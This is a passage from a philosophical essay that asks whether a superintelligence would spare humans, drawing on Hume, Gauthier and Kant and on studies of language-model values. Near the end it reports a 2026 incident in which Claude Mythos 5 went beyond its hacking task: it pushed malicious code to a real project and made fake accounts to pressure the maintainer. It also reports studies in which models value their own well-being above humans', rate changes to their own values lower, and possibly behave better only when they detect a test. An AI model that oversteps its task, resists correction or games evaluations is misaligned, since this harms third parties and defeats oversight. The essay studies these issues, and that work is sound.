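Even so, it wouldn't need many of them. Suppose it wanted to know what proportion of people would accept a certain bargain, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence. A random sample of

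1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 9,604

people would be enough, however large the population. That is about one person in 830,000. Some questions would need bigger groups, such as how a language changes or how a city governs itself, but it is hard to think of one that would need everybody.

A superintelligence that valued humans as subjects of study wouldn't have to leave them free. Some studies would require freedom, or at least subjects who believed they had it, because you can't learn how free people choose their leaders by watching prisoners. Others would require the opposite, such as a study of how people behave in a famine. Scientists who value mice for what they can learn from them breed the mice to suit their experiments and keep them in cages. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of chickens that farmers have bred to grow breasts so large that the birds can't walk. A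 superintelligence might similarly breed people to be easier to study.

*Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to superintelligences, advises them to avoid irreversible changes because they might regret them. This is a sensible reason not to destroy the last example of anything, but it may not protect living people. Botanists can preserve a plant in a seed bank after its meadow has gone, and a superintelligence might likewise be satisfied with frozen embryos and detailed records of human brains, and kill nearly everyone.

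### Rational creatures too weak to resist

In section III of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considers a case very like our position relative to a superintelligence. He imagines a rational species that lives among us but is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make us feel the effects of its resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat such a species gently, but that we would owe it no justice (quoted in Zagorac, *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*).

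Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises. He thinks people developed these rules because they benefit everyone who has to cooperate for them to work. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the weak creatures can obey us, surrender their possessions and resent it. But they take no part in the conventions that create rights. A considerate farmer feeds his horse and doesn't beat it, but he can sell it without asking. A superintelligence that treated humans this way might be kind to the man in the hut and still take the hut.

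Hume stipulates that his creatures are rational, so in his view reason alone doesn't entitle anyone to justice. Their gentle treatment comes from humanity, in the sense of fellow feeling, which a superintelligence might not have. Fellow feeling isn't very reliable even in people. Hume says that superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to abandon both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

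The philosopher David Gauthier developed the idea that morality rests on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that self-interested people have reason to accept limits on what they do to one another, because they all gain if everyone accepts them. People who keep their agreements can join in projects that cheats can't, provided that others can tell they are trustworthy. But people who have nothing to offer fall outside such an agreement. Gauthier also held that nobody should improve their own position by worsening someone else's, but he thought this rule had no rationale without the prospect of cooperation, so it wouldn't protect them either. On his theory, humans would have a claim on a superintelligence only while their cooperation was worth more to it than what it could take from them.

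Kantians object that people most need the protection of justice when they can't defend themselves. A burglar wrongs a man in a coma as much as he wrongs a man who could fight back. For a Kantian, an agreement is fair if every rational being it affects could accept it, regardless of what the weak can do to the strong. Hume's creatures resent what we do, and Kantians ask whether that resentment is justified, even if we will never feel its effects.

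An account based on Kantian respect for rational agents explains what the weak are owed much better than Gauthier's theory does. But it gives a superintelligence a motive to treat humans well only if the superintelligence accepts that kind of respect, and a self-interested one could ignore it. Gauthier's theory gives a motive even to an agent that cares for nobody, but only while the agent needs others.

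*Message to Any Future AI* bases one argument for benevolence on a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if he is going to pay her when they arrive. Once there, he will have no selfish reason to pay. But if his face shows that he won't, she will leave him to die, so he is better off being someone who keeps his word. Similarly, an AI that depended on humans while it was weak might benefit from becoming the kind that would look after them later. This works only if people can tell which kind of AI they are dealing with, and an AI that meant to break its word would try to look trustworthy. The argument also doesn't apply to the visitor from another star, which never needed anything from the man and so has no promise to keep.

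### The Meta-Golden Rule

The visitor may still wonder whether it is the most powerful thing in the galaxy. The statistician I. J. Good, an early writer on machines more intelligent than people, had a rule for beings in its position, which he called the Meta-Golden Rule. The novelist Vernor Vinge paraphrased it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought it a wonderful idea, but said most of his friends didn't believe it because it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

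The gain from treating humans well is clearer if a stronger being might be watching. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes powerful agents that test others by watching how they treat the weak, and are less generous to those that treat the weak harshly. The testers avoid severe punishments because someone may be testing them too.

Let c be what it costs a superintelligence to spare humans, and b what it would gain from a superior's good treatment. Let p be the amount by which sparing humans raises its chance of getting that treatment. Then it has reason to spare them if

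p × b > c

If c is one two-billionth of the Sun's energy and b is all of it, p needs to be only a little more than one in two billion. A cautious superintelligence might well think it foolish to take the risk.

However, p could be zero or negative. A superior might not care how anyone treats humans, or might want all available matter for its own projects and punish whoever left a planet unused. The superintelligence needs some reason to think a superior that rewards mercy is more likely than one that punishes it. Perhaps it has one, since beings that cooperate may be more likely to become powerful, but nobody has observed a superior to test this.

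The choice may also depend on which decision theory the superintelligence accepts, as *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* explains for the ordinary Golden Rule. On causal decision theory, an agent should do whatever will cause the best outcome, so sparing humans benefits the superintelligence only if a superior agent finds out and responds. On evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If the superintelligence thinks other powerful reasoners are much like itself, its own mercy is some evidence that they would be merciful too. That gives it a reason to spare humans even if nobody is watching, but a weak one if the others think very differently.

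The rule works only among agents that don't know whether they are at the top. An agent that knew it had no superiors would gain nothing by following it. The agent just below, if it knew this, would expect no mercy from above and would have no reason to show any, and the same would be true of every agent further down. A superintelligence might grow surer that it was at the top as it explored, although it could probably never prove that it wasn't in a simulation.

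Engineers might try to preserve the doubt. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI systems on which they wouldn't benefit from deceiving people. The paper claims only that researchers can test whether the worldview reduces deception, not that it is true. It might work on some systems, but a superintelligence would be very good at examining its own beliefs, and it would have reason to doubt one that engineers had chosen to influence its behaviour.

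### When the gap grows

The baker's position gets worse as the AI improves. Suppose it becomes ten times better at everything, so that it can make 10,000 chips or 1,000 loaves in an hour. Each loaf it bakes still means making 10 fewer chips, and trading with her still saves it at most 72 chips a day. But her fields could run its machinery for an hour, in which it could now make 10,000 chips.

Salib and Goldstein correctly argue that trade often becomes more valuable as an AI gets better at the work it cares about most. If the AI improves only at making chips, it gives up 100 chips for each loaf it makes itself, so her bread saves it up to 99 × 8 = 792 chips a day. But the fields are again worth 10,000, so although the AI has more to gain from trade than before, it would gain much more by taking her land.

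A superintelligence that valued people for their own sake would usually protect them better as it grew stronger, since it could cure more diseases and prevent more accidents. But much would depend on how it valued them. If it counted the baker's life as worth 5,000 chips a day, it would leave her alone while her fields were worth 1,000, but take them and let her starve once they were worth 10,000.

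Unlike a price of this kind, moral worth as premise 2 describes it gives others duties, and the duty not to kill someone for her land still holds when the land becomes more valuable. A superintelligence that accepted this duty would have the same reason to spare her no matter how far its abilities exceeded hers. It would also have that reason to spare the man in the hut, even though he bakes nothing.

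Human usefulness might still matter a great deal at first. While AIs depend on people to run power stations and build chip factories, trade and enforceable contracts could keep peace between them for some years. Researchers could use that time to learn how to build AIs that care about people even when people have nothing to trade.

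## Whether more capable AI systems show more regard for humans

People would have less need to trade with AI systems that cared about them anyway. If the shared-reason argument is right, a superintelligence would care about them. The argument doesn't specify how well a machine must reason before it cares, but if reasoning leads to regard for other reasoners, we might expect better reasoners to show more of it. Researchers can look for this trend in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models range from very weak reasoners to ones that have solved well-known open problems in mathematics.

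### What a clean test would need

Language models learn by predicting vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people condemning cruelty and defending the weak. Their developers then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. A model that says murder is wrong may have worked this out or may be repeating what it learned, so its answer is little evidence that it could have reached that view by reasoning.

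A clean test would improve a model's reasoning without changing its moral training. Suppose a company trained ten models that differed only in size, using the same text and the same moral training for each. If the larger ones treated people better, the cause might be their reasoning, or it might be only that larger models learn more from the same text, including what humans say about treating people well.

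An even cleaner test would leave morality out of the training. Engineers could train a model on mathematics, physics and simulated worlds, and see whether it began to give weight to other reasoners as it improved. This would be very hard because moral ideas turn up almost everywhere in human writing, including history, fiction and law, and a model that had never read about people would be difficult to question about them.

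Without a test like that, we can learn more from bad behaviour than from good behaviour. If a capable model treats people well, its moral training could explain why. But if it treats people badly despite that training, then training and reasoning together were not enough. Defenders of the shared-reason argument may be right to reply that the model doesn't yet reason well enough, but this reply becomes less convincing if the bad behaviour continues as models improve.

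### How to measure what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the values of 23 language models of very different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

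They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would predict the model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. Suppose x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5. The number in brackets is then 1, and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If the averages were equal, it would pick x half the time.

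Mazeika and colleagues found that utility scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. No set of scores would predict the choices of a model that answered at random. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

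So larger models seem to have more orderly preferences. This is some evidence that consistency improves with capability, as Kantians might hope, but the test doesn't measure whether the preferences are good. A paperclip maximiser would get a perfect score, because it would rank all 500 outcomes by how many paperclips it expected from each.

### Values that grow alike

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. At first sight, this is what a believer in moral convergence would predict.

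The researchers suspect a simpler cause, that the models learned from much the same data. Two students who study the same textbook will agree more as each learns it better, even if the book is wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training equally capable models on writing from very different cultures and centuries and checking whether their values still grew alike. They could also give models opposing values, let them argue and reflect, and check whether their values moved closer together. Mazeika and colleagues compared different models, so their result doesn't show that any model would change its values by thinking about them.

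In the same study, more capable models were also more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, though a few capable models were exceptions. This is encouraging for human safety, and it is the trend that the shared-reason argument predicts. But developers also train models to reject violence, and more capable models may just learn that lesson better.

More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their values were changed, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models actively resist such changes. The lower ratings are roughly what Tyre's empathy pill would lead us to expect, since an agent usually wants to keep the goals it has. They fit less well with Deutsch's view that a better thinker treats its goals as guesses, though he wouldn't count these models as general reasoners.

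### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The researchers used the same method to ask how much a model valued different people. They varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted a curve,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, and a and b are numbers that differ between countries. Suppose a is 1 for both of two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Ten lives in the first country have a utility of ln(10) + 0 ≈ 2.3, and one life in the second has a utility of ln(1) + 2.3 = 2.3. The model would then trade ten lives in the first country for one in the second.

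Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. The same model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

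If these figures reflect what GPT-4o values, they count against the idea that it values people because they can reason. Americans and Japanese people are equally able to reason about any subject, so a model that based moral worth on that ability would trade their lives one for one. The difference must come from something else, most likely a pattern in its training data or in how its developers trained it.

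The logarithmic curve is also an odd measure of moral worth. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, although the first step saves 9 more people and the second saves 900. Anyone who values each person equally would care far more about the second step. This may partly result from the method, though, because the utilities come from how reliably a model makes each choice, and a model can reliably choose to save more people in both cases.

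### A third option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o had ranked the countries because it had no option to say that it had no preference. They questioned it again about the same 11 countries. When they offered four answers, each favouring one side or the other, GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others. When they added a neutral fifth answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

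Mazeika and colleagues have a partial defence, because they asked each question in both orders. If a model didn't care and always answered "A", their method would count it as indifferent. Forcing a choice therefore doesn't by itself explain why GPT-4o favoured Japan. A manager may sincerely say that all the applicants are equally good and still hire mostly people from her old university, and her choices would then show a preference that she didn't report.

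But a choice under pressure may also tell us very little. A father who has to say which of his twins he would save might pick one to avoid losing both, and it would be unfair to conclude that he loves the other less. Khan and colleagues think a model largely constructs its answers to fit the form of the question. Either way, the ten-to-one figure is weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do if it controlled a supply of medicine, especially if it could draw lots.

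### The same question in a school essay

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) later gave Mazeika and colleagues' method a harder test. The researchers asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, similar questions in five settings. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and in the fifth it had no task besides the question. They used 50 outcomes, which make 1,225 pairs, and asked about each pair 20 times in each setting, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

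Models kept broadly the same order of preferences whatever they were writing. They ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. The average agreement between settings was 0.96, where 1 means that two rankings are identical.

The exchange rates varied across the five settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. A model that would trade ten of one thing for one of another in a news article might trade only four for one in a Reddit post. Rankings within the category of human life and rankings of outcomes that affected the AI itself were among the least stable.

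Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, valued human life inconsistently across writing tasks. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

Trhlik and colleagues found that more capable models seemed more sensitive to the setting. The typical exchange rate varied by a factor of 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and by 3.68 for Claude. So as a model improves, it may become more consistent within one setting but less consistent across settings. One possible reason is that capable models are better at predicting what the readers of an essay or a Reddit post would like to hear. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what its audience expects.

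Even a stable preference might not guide what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices, with about 9,100 for a typical model and subject, and reported a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. Philosophers who condemn eating meat but still eat it show the same kind of gap. A model's ranking of human lives, however fair, is therefore at best evidence for premise 3 of the shared-reason argument.

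### Whether longer reasoning changes the answer

If reasoning leads to regard for people, a model should treat them more equally when it reasons before answering. There is some evidence that it does. Mazeika has said that the rates at which models trade some people's lives for others' move much closer to one for one when the models reason first. This is probably the most favourable result for the shared-reason argument, because it suggests that the unequal rates were snap judgements that thinking corrected.

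Moral training could explain the change too. A politician asked which voters matter most may say something revealing if he answers at once, but with a minute to think, he will remember that he is supposed to say they all matter equally. A model that reasons before answering may likewise be giving the answer it was trained to give. A better test would use a moral question that its developers had not trained it on and that most human writers had got wrong, but people would have to agree on the right answer.

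Reasoning also changes models' answers when no moral truth favours one answer over another. Khan and colleagues had five models compare pairs of job cover letters. The letters in each pair had much the same content but expressed opposite cultural values, such as planning for the long term or for the short term. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, their ratings shifted significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. So a model that changes its answer after reasoning hasn't necessarily discovered anything.

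Other researchers have used the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on four OpenAI models, two of which reason at length before answering. It gave each model the lever case 1,000 times and a footbridge version 1,000 times. It then changed the wording of the prompts and found effects of between 69 and 100 percentage points. For example, "Should I pull the lever?" is a request for advice, and a model may refuse to give any without judging that pulling the lever is wrong.

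Because these effects are so large, nobody can tell from a single wording whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian or more Kantian. The difference matters for premise 5 because the two moralities would protect humans to very different degrees.

### How models judge human work

A superintelligence might accept that reasoners have moral worth and still think poorly of human reasoning. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, looked for an early sign of this in models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They borrowed their design from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. They had a model choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model.

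The models consistently tended to choose the item that a language model had described. Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports that the version published in PNAS found the same pattern for film summaries, and that the models favoured AI-written product descriptions more than human judges did. If the AI's descriptions were simply better, we would expect people to favour them about as strongly, unless models judge such writing better than people do.

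Laurito and colleagues warn that this bias could create a "gate tax", meaning that people might have to pay for an AI's help to get past other AIs. A small firm that wrote its own advertisements could lose customers to a rival that used AI, even if the rival's products were no better.

This bias is much weaker evidence about moral worth. A teacher who gives higher marks for neat handwriting may underrate an untidy child's ideas without thinking the child matters less. The models were also choosing between texts, and may not have considered who wrote them. Even so, the bias is relevant to Kornai's worry that a machine might not recognise humans as agents. If a superintelligence judged people's ability to reason by their prose, it might underrate some of them. On a threshold view, this would matter mainly for people near the threshold. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so current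 models may behave differently.

### An attack on a real project

A case from July 2026 comes closer to a decision that could hurt someone than stated preferences or choices between advertisements do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was measuring how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses to block hacking by its public models were off.

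Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond its task and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm, but Anthropic judged the behaviour severe (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

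AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation to find out why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

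This looks much like the case of the landlord who knows his tenant's boiler is leaking and does nothing. Mythos 5 could work out that people would get hurt, and it went ahead. If knowing this were enough to stop a good reasoner, it should have stopped Mythos 5, which also had whatever moral training Anthropic had given it.

But the landlord knows that his tenant exists, whereas Mythos 5 frequently reasoned during its attack that its targets were part of the simulation. If it believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, and the case would be a failure of knowledge more than of motive. In separate incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude had a good reason for the same mistake, because testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it.

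Mythos 5 had a much poorer excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues call its justifications invalid, and its answers to direct questions suggest that it could often tell when an attack would hurt someone real. The model may often have reached the conclusion it needed to finish its task. Slaveholders did something similar when they denied that the people they owned could fully reason. A defender of the shared-reason argument might find some hope in this comparison, because an agent that cared nothing for people would not need an excuse for harming them. But the model may have made excuses only because human writing is full of them, or because its training had taught it to sound as if it cared.

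The case also can't show that Mythos 5 had no motive to spare people. It kept within its task in 34 of the 43 runs, and a strong drive to complete the task might have outweighed a weak concern for others. Externalists and most internalists could both accept that description. Stating that an attack would harm real people is also different from sincerely judging that the attack is wrong. The case does clearly show that a capable reasoner can predict harm to people, say so, and still cause it.

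### Better behaviour or better guesses

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs more often stated that the models were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation.

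Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it takes to be real and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, its overall attack rate is

0.9 × 20% = 18%

and if a later version suspects a test in 60% of runs, the rate falls to

0.4 × 20% = 8%

The later version would look more than twice as safe, although it would be just as likely to attack whenever it thought the situation was real.

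A model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave better than it otherwise would, to please the evaluators, or worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked partly because it had decided that the people weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is sensible, since a model that can convince itself that people are simulated could also do so outside a test.

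Neither explanation of the improvement supports the shared-reason argument very strongly. If better training made the newer models safer, their developers deserve the credit, and a developer who left that training out might get a different result. If the models behaved well because they thought someone was watching, they did so to avoid getting caught rather than out of regard for people. Their reasoning might still have made them care more about people, but evaluators could only find that out with tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests, and these will be harder to design as the models improve.
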